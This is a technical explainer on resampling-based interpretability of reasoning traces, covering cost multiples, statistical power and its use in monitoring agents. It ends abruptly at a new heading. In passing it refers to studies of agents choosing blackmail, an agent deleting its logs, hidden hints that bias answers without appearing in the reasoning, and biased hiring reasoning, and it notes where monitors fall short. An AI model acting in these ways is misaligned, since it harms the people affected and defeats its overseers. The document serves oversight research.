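# The cost of rollout-based interpretability and its use in monitoring deployed reasoning models

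## How resampling measures which reasoning steps matter

Rollout-based interpretability is a method for finding out which parts of a language model's written reasoning affect its final answer. A researcher cuts the reasoning off partway, lets the model continue from there many times, and counts how often it gives each answer. Comparing the counts from just before and just after a sentence shows how much that sentence changed the probability of each answer. The method applies to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace, before they reply or act. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples.

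People who oversee AI systems read reasoning traces for signs of error or bad intent. But a trace can run to hundreds of sentences, and their wording is a poor guide to which ones decided the outcome. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) compares two sentences from one model's attempt at a competition geometry problem. The first suggests that the model may have "made an error in the problem setup". The second, about eighty steps later, suggests that the error may be "in the coordinate assignment for point A". Both look like routine self-checking. When the researchers resampled from each point, they found that the first sentence had not changed the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer. The second uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

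### One trace is a single draw

A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each position, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the pick is by making each token's probability proportional to exp(score / T). As T approaches zero, the top-scoring token is always picked, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. At higher temperatures, less likely tokens are sometimes picked. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, a second setting that excludes the least likely tokens, which make up the last 5% or so of the probability.

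Two runs on the same prompt can diverge in the first sentence and end in different answers. Any one trace is a sample from a very large set of traces that the model could have written. Suppose a trace contains the sentence "wait, let me check that" and ends in the right answer. The trace alone doesn't show whether the check helped, because the model might have reached that answer anyway. Finding out requires looking at what happens in the other traces. Macar and colleagues conclude that a single trace is an inadequate basis for claims about what caused an answer.

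Researchers cannot write down the full distribution over traces, but they can fix a prefix, meaning the prompt plus every step up to a chosen point, and sample what follows. Each continuation, run through to the final answer or action, is a rollout, and drawing many rollouts from one prefix is resampling. In conference slides on *Thought Branches* (2026), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues compare the trace to activations, the internal numbers that a network computes on its way to a single token. On this view, the steps of a trace are intermediate states of a longer computation, written in English.

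Studies define a step differently. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and Macar treat each sentence as a step because a sentence often states one proposition and a trace has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens. Du and colleagues split traces at blank lines, which gave them from a few dozen to more than a thousand steps per trace.

### The procedure

To measure how much a reasoning step matters, researchers draw one batch of rollouts from the point just before the step and another from the point just after it, then compare the outcomes of the two batches. For a mathematics problem, the outcome is the final answer. For an agent, it may be a type of behavior. Macar and colleagues, for example, had another language model sort each response into one of six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. The batch drawn after one step is also the batch drawn before the next, so one batch per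 position is enough to score the whole trace.

In the batch drawn from s, the model writes a replacement step, T, and continues from there. Deleting a sentence from a finished trace and leaving the rest in place takes less compute, but tends to show very little. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) lists such single-step edits among its negative results, because the model could still recover the correct answer from other steps even after an edit to an important one. This is to be expected, since if sentence 40 works out a number and sentence 41 uses it, deleting sentence 40 removes hardly any information. Resampling avoids the problem by also discarding everything after the step.

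### Forced answers and KL divergence

An older shortcut skips the rollouts. The researcher stops the model mid-trace and makes it answer at once, which costs a few tokens instead of a full continuation. If F(s) stands for the distribution of answers that the model gives when stopped at s, then

forced-answer importance of S = KL( F(s) ‖ F(s + S) )

The symbol KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. For distributions P and Q over the same set of answers,

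KL( P ‖ Q ) = sum over answers a of P(a) × ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

The divergence is the average, weighted by P, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In an invented example, half of the rollouts from s give the answer 19 and half give 20, while 90% of the rollouts from s + S give 19 and 10% give 20. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Swapping P and Q gives 0.37, so a study has to use the same order throughout. If an answer appears in the first batch but not the second, the formula divides by zero. A small batch can miss a rare answer by chance, so an implementation has to smooth the counts.

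Resampling importance applies the same formula to full rollouts. Writing p(A | s) for the distribution of final answers that follow from s,

resampling importance of S = KL( p(A | s) ‖ p(A | s + S) )

The only change to the procedure is that the model can finish its reasoning before it answers, but this affects which sentences are found to be important.

### The number 66666

Bogdan and Macar illustrate this by asking a 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek R1 family how many digits the base-16 number 66666 has when written in base 2. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, or bits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero is dropped. Overlooking this gives the tempting but wrong answer of 5 × 4 = 20.

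By sentence 8 the model had multiplied five by four, and in sentence 11 it concluded that the number had 20 bits, which was the tempting but wrong answer. The share of rollouts ending in the right answer fell steadily over this stretch. In sentence 12 the model wrote that it should make sure, and in sentence 13 it proposed another method: "maybe I can calculate the value of 66666₁₆ in decimal", and count the bits from there. The share of correct rollouts rose sharply at sentence 13. The model then carried out the proposal. It arrived at 419,430 in sentence 32, placed this between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, and reached 19 bits in sentence 41. It then identified the conflict with its earlier answer, redid the arithmetic, and in sentence 66 gave the leading zeros as the explanation.

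Sentence 13 contains no arithmetic. If the model is forced to answer right after it, the model has only its earlier figure of 20 bits to go on, so it answers wrongly. The forced-answer method therefore assigns no importance to sentence 13, even though that sentence put the reasoning on the right course. If the method assigns importance to any sentence, it will be a much later one, where the calculation is nearly complete. The same bias should appear wherever a plan comes well before its execution, and the plan is usually the part worth catching when monitoring an agent.

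Of five published examples of replacements the model wrote for sentence 13, three led to a wrong answer, including a proposal to go through the digits in binary one at a time. Two led to the right answer, and one of those restated sentence 13 by proposing to convert the number to decimal first.

### Filtering out paraphrases

Such near-repeats distort the comparison by hiding the sentence's effect. Suppose that 90% of rollouts reach the correct answer with the original sentence, but only 30% do after a sentence with a different meaning. Suppose also that nine times in ten, the model's replacement is a paraphrase that works as well as the original. The resampled rollouts then reach the correct answer in 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% of cases. This is only 6 percentage points below the original rate, so the sentence appears to matter little, even though changing its meaning lowers the rate by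 60 points.

Counterfactual importance deals with this by throwing the paraphrases out:

counterfactual importance of S = KL( p(A | s, T ≉ S) ‖ p(A | s + S) )

The sign ≉ means "differs in meaning from". To decide which replacements differ, Macar and colleagues use a small language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures their similarity. They keep only the rollouts whose replacement sentence has below-median similarity to the original. In the invented case above, the filter alone accounts for the sixtyfold gap between resampling importance (about 0.02) and counterfactual importance (about 1.03).

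In that same case, the filter discards nine out of ten rollouts, so a batch of 100 leaves 10. Du and colleagues object that when the model is close to deterministic, the number of usable rollouts approaches zero and the estimate becomes very noisy. The cut-off is also a convention. Because it is set at the median, it always splits the replacements in half, whether or not half of them really mean something different.

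### Ideas that come back

Even a replacement with a different meaning may only delay the original idea. A model that doesn't state its plan at sentence 20 can state it at sentence 26 and carry on as before, which makes the plan look unimportant. Macar and colleagues measure this tendency, which they call resilience. They resample from the step and search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the match is close enough, they resample from that sentence and search again. The resilience score is the number of consecutive rounds in which the idea reappears, up to a set maximum.

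The procedure also yields rollouts in which the idea never returns, and the group builds its strictest measure, counterfactual++ importance, on those alone. With Tⱼ for the sentence at position j of the new text and i for the position of S,

counterfactual++ importance of S = KL( p(A | s, Tⱼ ≉ S for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A | s + S) )

In the blackmail scenario, ordinary counterfactual importance was similar for every kind of sentence, while the stricter measure distinguished planning sentences from the rest. But because the stricter measure selects rollouts by what happens after the cut, it can include some that lack the idea only because the model changed direction for an unrelated reason. That reason may itself have changed the outcome, so these cases could partly explain a high score.

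### Advantage

All the measures so far are based on KL divergence, which doesn't show whether a step raised or lowered accuracy. In the invented case where the share of 19s rises from 50% to 90%, the score is 0.51. It would also be 0.51 if the share fell to 10%. Du and colleagues add that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate the score. Suppose half of the rollouts give 19 both before and after a step, but most of the wrong ones move from 20 to 21, so the share of 20s drops from 50% to 5%. The divergence is about 1.15, more than double the score of the step that raised accuracy by 40 percentage points, even though accuracy hasn't changed.

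Their alternative comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. Choose a yes-or-no outcome and let the reward r be 1 if it occurs and 0 if not. The value V(s) is the probability of r = 1 over continuations from s. The Q-value Q(s, S) is the same probability once the model has committed to step S. The advantage is the difference:

advantage of S = Q(s, S) − V(s)

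The estimated advantage is the difference between the fractions of successful rollouts in the two batches. For the second geometry sentence quoted earlier, it is about 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. Du and colleagues call a step consequential when there is at least a 95% probability that its advantage exceeds 0.1 in either direction. They usually define success as ending in the same answer as the original trace, whether or not that answer is correct, and call the result self-advantage. An investigator could also choose a different outcome, such as "the agent sends the email". Macar and colleagues also used a signed difference instead of KL divergence when they studied a model that decided whether to interview job candidates, since the decision was yes or no.

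The advantages along a trace sum to the final value minus the initial value, because the value after each step is the value before the next. For self-advantage, the final value is 1 because the finished trace matches itself. If the model had a 97% chance of giving its answer before the first step, the advantages of all the steps sum to 0.03.

### Where the measures disagree

A step can be necessary to an argument and still have zero advantage. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model evaluating a logical expression, such as "(true and false) or false", and reaching the right answer from every prefix. The argument depends on the step "true and false gives false", and the answer might well have been wrong if the step had said "gives true" instead. But the step's advantage is zero because the model would have written it, or something equivalent, anyway. Counterfactual importance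 is meant to capture this kind of necessity, but it requires resampled steps that differ in meaning, and here the model never produces one.

Du and colleagues consider the zero correct, because the step gives an observer no new information about what the model will do. This seems right as an account of prediction, but it is less helpful to someone investigating an incident. If an agent deletes its logs in 100 rollouts out of 100, the prompt alone has determined the outcome, and every step in the trace has zero advantage. Resampling therefore finds nothing inside the trace when misconduct is most consistent. The method needs outcomes that vary. Macar and colleagues picked the model for their hiring study because its decisions varied, then kept the eight prompts with the most useful variation, which averaged 46% yes. When every rollout ends the same way, an investigator can conclude that the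 cause precedes the reasoning and should start changing the prompt.

### When a check can take place

How useful these measures are for oversight depends on when the results arrive. Blocking monitoring holds an action until the check is done, so the user has to wait for the analysis. Asynchronous monitoring lets the action go ahead and finishes the check soon afterwards, in time to halt the agent's next moves or undo the last one, but too late to prevent an irreversible action. Offline monitoring examines stored traces in a later investigation, where an analysis may take hours. Macar and colleagues describe their method as "more suitable for offline analysis than real-time monitoring" for now, because of the compute it requires. They expect that choosing more carefully which positions to resample could substantially reduce the compute needed.

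## What published studies spent on rollouts

Few researchers who resample reasoning traces have published what it cost them, but the cost can be estimated from a study's design. The useful measure is the cost multiple, the number of tokens used for the analysis divided by the number of tokens in the trace. At a multiple of 100, explaining one answer takes as many tokens as writing a hundred answers of the same length.

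### Deriving the cost multiple

Suppose a trace has L tokens in n steps of equal length, and a researcher draws R rollouts from the point just before each step. Suppose also that a rollout is, on average, as long as the part of the trace it replaces. Rollouts from before the first step then run to L tokens each, rollouts from before the second step run to L × (n − 1)/n, and so on down to L/n for the last step. The sum over all steps is

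total tokens = R × L × (n + 1) / 2

Dividing by L, and ignoring the 1 when n is large, gives

cost multiple ≈ R × n / 2

If a 100-token trace has four equal steps and each step gets ten rollouts, the rollouts from successive steps are 100, 75, 50 and 25 tokens long. The 40 rollouts total 2,500 tokens, or 25 times the length of the trace.

The formula counts one batch per position because neighboring steps share a batch. Drawing fresh rollouts for both sides of every step would double the total to R × n.

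Early positions use the most tokens because their rollouts are the longest. The first half of the positions accounts for about three quarters of the tokens, so a researcher who stops sampling at the midpoint saves only about a quarter of them. This limits the savings from stopping once the answer is settled. In the trace about the number 66666, every rollout agreed after the first 74 sentences, so further sampling could add nothing, but the positions with the longest rollouts had already been sampled.

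### An estimate for Thought Anchors

Bogdan and Macar published no token count for *Thought Anchors*, so the token totals here are estimates from the formula. They analyzed 20 traces, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten math problems, and drew 100 rollouts per sentence. The traces averaged 144.2 sentences and 4,208 tokens. The rollouts for a trace therefore used about 100 × 144.2 / 2, or 7,200, times as many tokens as the trace itself. That is about 30 million tokens per trace and 600 million for all 20.

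The estimate assumes that sentences are equally long, that rollouts are as long as the text they replace, and that the researchers sampled every position to the end. It also multiplies two averages, which understates the average compute because traces with more sentences usually have more tokens. Given the spread that Bogdan and Macar report, correcting for this could add at most about 15%. A larger error could arise if a model tends to ramble after losing a good plan, because its rollouts would then be longer than the text they replace.

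Bogdan and Macar also used tokens to find problems with varied outcomes. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems and kept ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. If those 10,000 answers were as long as the traces they later analyzed, the search took 42 million tokens, more than resampling a typical trace did, though the easier problems probably needed fewer. They then repeated the whole resampling experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with another 20 traces.

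### Branching at every token

Earlier work sampled at every token, on much shorter answers. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for single tokens that decide an outcome. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write one answer to a question. At each token of that answer, they listed up to ten possible tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. They then averaged the outcomes, weighting each possible token by its probability.

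This took about 1 million tokens per answer, which cost roughly $2 at GPT-3.5's price. The whole study cost about $500. Because of the expense, it covered only about 30 questions for most of its seven tasks.

Token-level branching uses more tokens because it samples from more positions and needs a separate batch for every plausible alternative at each position. With an average of b alternatives per position, the cost multiple becomes b × R × L / 2. For example, a 200-token answer with 1.7 alternatives per position would need about 1 million tokens at 30 samples each. Branching lets the researcher learn what follows a token that the model had only a 5% chance of choosing, which ordinary resampling would reach about five times in 100 rollouts.

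Applying the same approach to a *Thought Anchors* trace would take far more compute. One hundred rollouts at each of 4,208 tokens, with no branching, would generate about 885 million tokens, 210,000 times the length of the trace. That is 29 times as many as sampling at each sentence would generate, because the average sentence has 29 tokens.

*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *Forking Paths*, used 200 samples per alternative on 100 multiple-choice questions and two 8-billion-parameter models. It sampled at every token for the model that wrote short answers and at every sentence for the reasoning model, whose traces were much longer. The dataset came to 1.77 billion tokens, or almost 9 million for each answer analyzed, even though continuations were capped at 400 tokens for one model and 1,536 for the other.

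Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the best record of actual machine time in *Cliff Tokens*. They used 64 rollouts at every token to search for tokens where the chance of a correct answer suddenly drops. Seven models with at most 8 billion parameters each wrote one answer to each of 230 mathematics problems. Resampling those 1,610 answers took about 4,047 hours on Nvidia A100 GPUs.

| Benchmark | Traces | GPU-hours | Average per trace |
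|---|---|---|---|
| GSM1K (grade-school problems) | 700 | 392 | 34 minutes |
| MATH500 (harder competition problems) | 700 | 2,087 | 3 hours |
| AIME 2025 (a selective competition) | 210 | 1,568 | 7.5 hours |

Ko and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to length. They derive the same rule for single tokens: N rollouts per token on a trace of T tokens generate about N × T² / 2 tokens in total, so a trace twice as long requires four times as many. Their reported hours are also lower than the full method would need, because they capped rollouts at 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the benchmark, and stopped sampling a trace once 20 consecutive tokens had produced no correct rollouts.

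### What researchers left out to save compute

The group also tested wider sampling intervals. Checking every fourth token would have cut the compute by three quarters, but it found only 41% of the sudden drops. Checking every 32nd token found 35%. A drop and a recovery within the same interval cancel out when only the two ends are compared.

That result is weaker evidence against sentence-level sampling than it appears. Ko and colleagues scored the wider intervals against their own token-by-token results, which they treated as correct, so any false alarm in those results counts as a miss for the wider intervals. The loss matters to a researcher who wants to find the exact word, but someone who wants to know whether a sentence changed the outcome needs only the net change across it.

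Du and colleagues drew 50 rollouts per step and saved compute by leaving out long traces. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the median trace had 11 to 15 steps, so the rollouts took roughly 300 times the compute of the trace itself. With its thinking mode on, their smallest model wrote about 300 steps on a typical AIME problem, which raised the multiple to 7,500. They discarded thinking traces of more than 600 steps, which left 81% of them. The discarded traces probably include many of the problems that were hardest for the model, so the results for thinking models describe shorter and perhaps easier cases.

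For the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues took 20 traces from each of four models and drew 100 rollouts per sentence. For the hiring study, they generated 500 traces for each version of a resume but resampled only once from each sentence. Resampling a trace of n sentences therefore took about n / 2 times the compute of generating it, a hundredth of the multiple for the blackmail scenario. One rollout reveals almost nothing about one sentence, so they grouped the sentences for each resume into 32 clusters by meaning and averaged the effect within each cluster.

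The design with fewer rollouts can show that calling a candidate overqualified tends to lead to a rejection, but not which sentence led to the rejection in a particular trace, which someone investigating a single incident would want to know.

At the low end, *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) describes a procedure that draws five short continuations from each of about five points in an answer. On grade-school problems, the original answers averaged 235 tokens and the whole procedure used about 1,500, so the analysis added a little over five times as many tokens as the answer contained. The total is low in large part because the answers are short. Five samples are far too few to measure a modest change at any one step.

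### Reading and generating

A token count doesn't distinguish between two kinds of work. As *Adaptive Context Parallelism for Production LLM Serving* (2026) explains, a model first reads its input in a stage called prefill, then generates new tokens one at a time in a stage called decode. The model keeps intermediate results for each processed token in memory, in the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every later token. With prefix caching, a request that begins with the same text as an earlier request can reuse the results for that text.

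Prefix caching works unusually well for resampling because all 100 rollouts from a position share one prefix, and each prefix contains the one before it. Without caching, the model would process the whole prefix again for every rollout. Prefixes and rollouts each average half a trace in length, so this would mean processing another 30 million tokens for a *Thought Anchors* trace. With perfect caching, the model processes the prompt and the 4,208-token trace only once.

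How much caching saves depends on the computation and time needed to read a token compared with generating one. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) uses a standard approximation in which a model with N parameters performs 2N arithmetic operations per token, read or generated. By that estimate, caching at most halves the computation. It usually saves a smaller share of the time, because a GPU can read many prompt tokens at once but has to generate a rollout's tokens in order. The model still has to generate the 30 million tokens and attend to the cached prefix for each one. The approximation ignores this extra computation, which grows with the length of the trace.

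Caching helps forced answers much more. In the same paper, stopping a model and reading its preferred answer takes about 10 tokens of processing once the prefix is cached. Checking after each of 144 sentences would take about 1,440 tokens, a third of the trace's length. Forced answers therefore remain attractive even though they tend to miss plans such as sentence 13 in the 66666 example.

By reducing memory use, shared prefixes also let a GPU run more rollouts together. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving Engines* (2026) calculates how many requests fit in memory for an 8-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia L4, a small data-center GPU. At most 15 requests of 4,096 tokens fit if they share nothing, and 139 fit if 90% of each request is a common prefix. By the same arithmetic, about 29 rollouts fit if the trace is cut halfway through.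 Rollouts from early positions, which are the longest, therefore benefit least from sharing.

To generate a token, a GPU has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. When rollouts run together in a batch, one fetch can serve all of them, so batching reduces the GPU time per token without changing the number of tokens.

*Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) found that prefix caching sped up reasoning models of 14 billion parameters or more but slowed down 7-billion-parameter models. The slowdown may not occur in resampling, because those tests used ordinary benchmark questions, which share prefixes less than rollouts do.

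### Total compute and delay

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), which compares ways to use extra compute on a question, measures methods by the number of tokens they generate, because the time a method takes varies with the machines and with how many samples they generate at once. Resampling can generate many tokens without a long wait, because no rollout depends on the result of another and almost all of the work can run in parallel.

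With enough hardware, a researcher could start each batch of rollouts as soon as the model has written its prefix. If the rollouts run at the same speed as the original trace and match it in length, they would all finish at about the same time as the trace, and the analysis would add almost no delay. But a *Thought Anchors* trace has about 14,400 rollouts, and by the end all of them would be running at once. Based on the L4's memory figures, an 8-billion-parameter model would need roughly 500 GPUs to hold them, while a single GPU could produce the original answer.

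In practice, the slowest rollout sets the finishing time, and some rollouts run much longer than the original. The resilience measure takes even longer because each round starts from a sentence that the previous round produced, so the rounds must run in sequence no matter how many GPUs are available.

### Prices and longer traces

At the $2 per million tokens that GPT-3.5 cost in 2024, analyzing one *Thought Anchors* trace with 30 million tokens would cost about $60, and analyzing all 20 would cost about $1,200. At $10 per million, analyzing one trace would cost about $300. For any current model, the simplest estimate is the price of generating the original trace multiplied by 7,200, so a trace that cost 5 cents to generate would cost $360 to analyze.

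These figures cover generated tokens only. A customer who also pays for input could be charged for 30 million more tokens, unless the provider discounts cached text. A 50% batch discount, for jobs that the provider can run when it has spare capacity, would cut the $360 to $180. Batch processing suits a later investigation, where the results can wait for hours.

Cheaper chips reduce the cost of analyzing a trace and the cost of generating it by the same proportion, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Model size doesn't affect the ratio either, because it scales both costs equally. Even for an organization that can afford to run a model a million times a day, fully analyzing one answer costs as much as generating thousands.

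The cost multiple rises with the number of steps in a trace. At 100 rollouts per step, it reaches 250,000 for a trace of 5,000 steps. If those steps were as long as the sentences in *Thought Anchors*, the trace would contain about 146,000 tokens and the analysis would generate about 36 billion. Even at the 2024 price of $2 per million tokens, analyzing that one trace would cost about $73,000.

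## How many rollouts a reliable answer needs

The compute required rises in proportion to the number of rollouts per step, so drawing 10 rollouts instead of the 100 that Bogdan and Macar drew would save 90% of it. Whether 10 are enough depends mostly on how large an effect the researcher wants to detect and how many steps they test at once.

### The error in one comparison

Suppose that a share p of all the rollouts a model could produce from a prefix would end in the right answer. The share in a batch of n rollouts will miss p by chance, typically by about one standard error:

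standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

The standard error is largest when p is 0.5, at 0.05 for a batch of 100. About 95% of batches give a rate within two standard errors of the true one, so 50 right answers out of 100 are consistent with any true rate from about 40% to 60%. A step's advantage is the difference between the rates of right answers in two batches. Because both batches add error, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07 for two batches of 100 and 0.10 for two batches of 50. Du and colleagues drew 50 rollouts per step, and their threshold for a consequential step was a difference of 0.1, which chance alone could easily produce.

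Anyone planning such a comparison has to accept two risks. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when the step has no effect, and the power is the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. The usual choices are 5% and 80%. If the outcome has a rate of p₁ before the step and p₂ after it, each of the two positions needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

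rollouts. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a shift from 0.4 to 0.6, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 94. The last column below shows the cost multiple if all positions in a 144-step trace, the average length in *Thought Anchors*, get that many rollouts.

| Outcome rate before and after the step | Rollouts per position | Cost multiple |
|---|---|---|
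| 0.3 to 0.7 | 21 | 1,500 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 94 | 6,800 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 388 | 28,000 |
| 0.475 to 0.525 | 1,566 | 113,000 |

Halving the shift to be detected roughly quadruples the number of rollouts needed. Du and colleagues calculated that with two batches of 50 rollouts, as in their own design, they could reliably detect a shift of 28 percentage points when the starting rate is near 50%, or 17 points when it is near 10%. To detect a shift of 10 points, they would have needed about 392 rollouts per position.

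Large effects take far fewer rollouts to detect. About 14 rollouts in each condition would be enough to detect the effect of the geometry sentence, which raised a model's chance of reaching its answer from 52% to 94%. Ten or 20 rollouts per step may therefore be enough to find the few steps that determined an answer, but they are too few to show that the other steps had no effect.

### Rare outcomes

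Misconduct by a deployed agent may be far less common than a wrong answer to a math problem. If an outcome has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 rollouts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A 95% chance of seeing it takes about 3,000 rollouts. If it doesn't appear in 100 rollouts, its true rate could still be as high as 3%.

Comparing rare outcomes takes even more rollouts. By the formula above, detecting a step that raises the probability of an outcome from 0.001 to 0.002 would take about 23,500 rollouts on each side of the comparison. Detecting one that raises it to 0.01 would take about 1,060 on each side.

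An investigator who already has a trace in which the agent misbehaved has an easier task. The probability of misconduct rises along that trace from 0.001 at the start to 1 at the end, so some steps must account for large increases, and 100 rollouts per position would reveal them. That many rollouts would probably miss an early rise from 0.001 to 0.01, even if the agent first turned toward the misconduct there.

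### False alarms across a long trace

A 5% risk of a false alarm is tolerable for one step, but in a 144-step trace where no step had any effect, it would produce about seven false alarms. In traces that Du and colleagues generated from their smallest model with its thinking mode off, 1.8% of steps were consequential. At that rate, 144 steps would contain two or three consequential steps, and false alarms would outnumber them. False alarms also tend to come in pairs because neighboring steps share a batch of rollouts. If that batch scores high by chance, the step before it looks helpful and the step after it looks harmful.

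The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 144 steps, this raises the 1.96 in the formula to about 3.58, so detecting a shift from 0.4 to 0.6 takes 234 rollouts per position instead of 94.

To check how reliable the uncorrected test is on real traces, Du and colleagues randomly split the 50 rollouts at each position into two halves and looked at whether the steps that stood out in one half also stood out in the other. Only 10% to 36% did, depending on the model and the outcome. The measured effects also shrank in the other half, to between 15% and 59% of their original size, because selecting the largest differences favors those exaggerated by chance.

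### How small batches inflate importance scores

Sampling noise can push an estimated advantage in either direction, but it nearly always gives a step with no effect a positive KL divergence score, because a divergence can't be negative and two batches from the same distribution rarely match exactly. If k answers are all fairly common and each batch has n rollouts, a step with no effect scores about (k − 1) / n on average. With 100 rollouts per batch, that is 0.01 for two answers and 0.09 for ten equally common answers. A real shift from 50% to 70% on a two-answer question would also score about 0.09. A researcher can estimate this baseline without new rollouts by pooling the two batches, repeatedly splitting the pool at random, and averaging the scores.

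The similarity filter raises the smallest shift that can be detected reliably, because it shrinks one of the two batches being compared. *Thought Anchors* sets the filter's cutoff at the median over the whole dataset, so a given sentence may keep far fewer than half of its replacements. Bogdan and Macar warn that estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten remain. Comparing ten rollouts with 100 gives a standard error of up to 0.17, so only a shift of about 46 percentage points could be detected reliably. Drawing more rollouts after the step hardly helps, since nearly all of the error comes from the batch of ten.

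A researcher who needs 94 usable rollouts would have to draw 940 if one replacement in ten differs in meaning, and 9,400 if one in a hundred does. If the replacements never differ in meaning, no number of rollouts will be enough.

This shortage affects some kinds of sentence more than others. In the traces that Bogdan and Macar studied, resampling often changed the meaning of plans and expressions of doubt, but less often changed the meaning of calculations and restatements of the problem. Calculations therefore have a higher floor, which should inflate their scores. Plans and expressions of doubt still scored higher, so this bias can't explain the difference.

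### Pooling neighboring steps

The comparisons so far use only the two batches next to a step. If the outcome rate stays level for many steps in a row, a researcher can combine the batches from those steps. Changepoint detection does this by estimating where the rate changes and combining the batches between those points.

Bigelow and colleagues drew 30 rollouts per token in *Forking Paths* and used changepoint detection to analyze them. To test whether fewer would have been enough, they counted the changepoints again using subsets of the 30. Subsets of 10 to 20 gave counts very close to the originals, so they concluded that they could have run the study with half the compute.

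That conclusion rests on a fairly weak test. A subset of 20 shares two thirds of its data with the full 30, so some agreement is automatic. The group also compared the number of changepoints, while someone investigating an incident needs their locations. Even with all 30 rollouts, the detector tended to report spurious changes in answers where little happened, until the group adjusted a noise setting by hand and added a little random noise to the data.

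Du and colleagues tested their version more thoroughly. They assume that the value is constant except for jumps at individual steps. An algorithm finds the set of jumps that best fits the counts, with a penalty for each added jump. They set the penalty so that the algorithm found jumps in no more than 2% of simulated traces with a constant value. They then pooled all the rollouts from the constant stretches on either side of each jump, and kept the jump only if it met their standard for a consequential step and the data were enough to identify the exact step. For self-advantage, they kept 7,563 of 17,310 candidate jumps, with a median size of about 0.31.

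With 25 steps on each side of a jump and 50 rollouts per step, the comparison uses 1,250 rollouts on each side, which reduces the standard error from 0.10 to 0.02. In simulations with 50 rollouts per step, the group compared this approach with testing each step separately for a change above 0.1, with and without the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the share of flagged steps that are false alarms.

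| Method | Finds a jump of 0.15 | Finds a jump of 0.2 | Finds a jump of 0.3 | Flags a trace with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests | 18–19% | 38–42% | 81–82% | 14–25% |
| Separate tests, corrected | at most 1.3% | at most 4.8% | at most 33% | at most 0.2% |
| Pooling | 46–54% | 73–77% | 96% | 0.01–0.04% |

The simulated traces favored pooling, since each one either stayed level or contained one clean jump. But when the group repeated the split-half check on real traces, 97% to 99% of the steps that pooling selected in one half held up in the other. Each half had 25 rollouts per step, so 25 may be enough for reliable labels, though it will miss some steps that 50 would find.

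Pooling can mislead when the value changes gradually. If the value rises steadily over five steps, the method labels a single step as consequential in 81% of cases, even though no single step accounts for the rise. Du and colleagues estimate that such gradual rises occur in 2% to 13% of traces, most often in the thinking model's traces. Gradual rises may be more common when something outside the trace influences the model. Macar and colleagues studied hints that changed a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning and found that the bias usually built up over many sentences.

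Pooling also helps less near the end of a trace. A step just before an agent acts has few later steps to pool with, though it may be the one an investigator most wants to examine. The researcher also still has to sample every position. At 50 rollouts per step, analyzing a 144-step trace takes about 3,600 times as much compute as generating it.

### Pooling similar sentences across traces

The hiring study by Macar and colleagues used a single rollout per sentence and pooled similar sentences instead of neighboring ones. Each of the eight resumes appeared under four names that suggested a Black or White man or woman, for a total of 2,000 traces per resume.

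With one rollout before a sentence and one after it, the measured change in the decision can only be −1, 0 or 1. When about half of the decisions are yes, the standard error of this change is 0.71. Averaging over 1,000 sentences in a cluster reduces the error to about 0.02. The average needs as many rollouts as an ordinary comparison of the same precision, but they are spread over many traces.

Some of the results are hard to guess from the text. Mentioning a strength unrelated to the job, such as speaking both English and Spanish, often lowered the chance of an interview. Sentences such as "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already settled it.

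The group then compared traces for the Black female and White male names. Sentences that raised the chance of an interview tended to be more common for the Black female name. The correlation of 0.25 is statistically significant (p = 0.004) but modest, accounting for about 6% of the variation.

Macar and colleagues fitted a mediation model to estimate how much of the difference in decisions was due to differences in the reasoning. The model is a regression that predicts each decision from the candidate's group and the kinds of sentences in the trace. On average, the sentences accounted for 77.5% of the total effect of ethnicity and gender, and the result was significant for five of the eight resumes.

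The 77.5% is weaker evidence about causes than the cluster effects. As the group notes, the mediation model doesn't use resampling. It uses only which sentences appeared alongside which decisions, so a sentence that only states a rejection could account for much of the difference. The paper also mentions 32 clusters per resume, but the regression has 16 mediators, supposedly one per cluster. The p-value for the correlation fits 16 clusters much better than 32.

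### Stopping a test early

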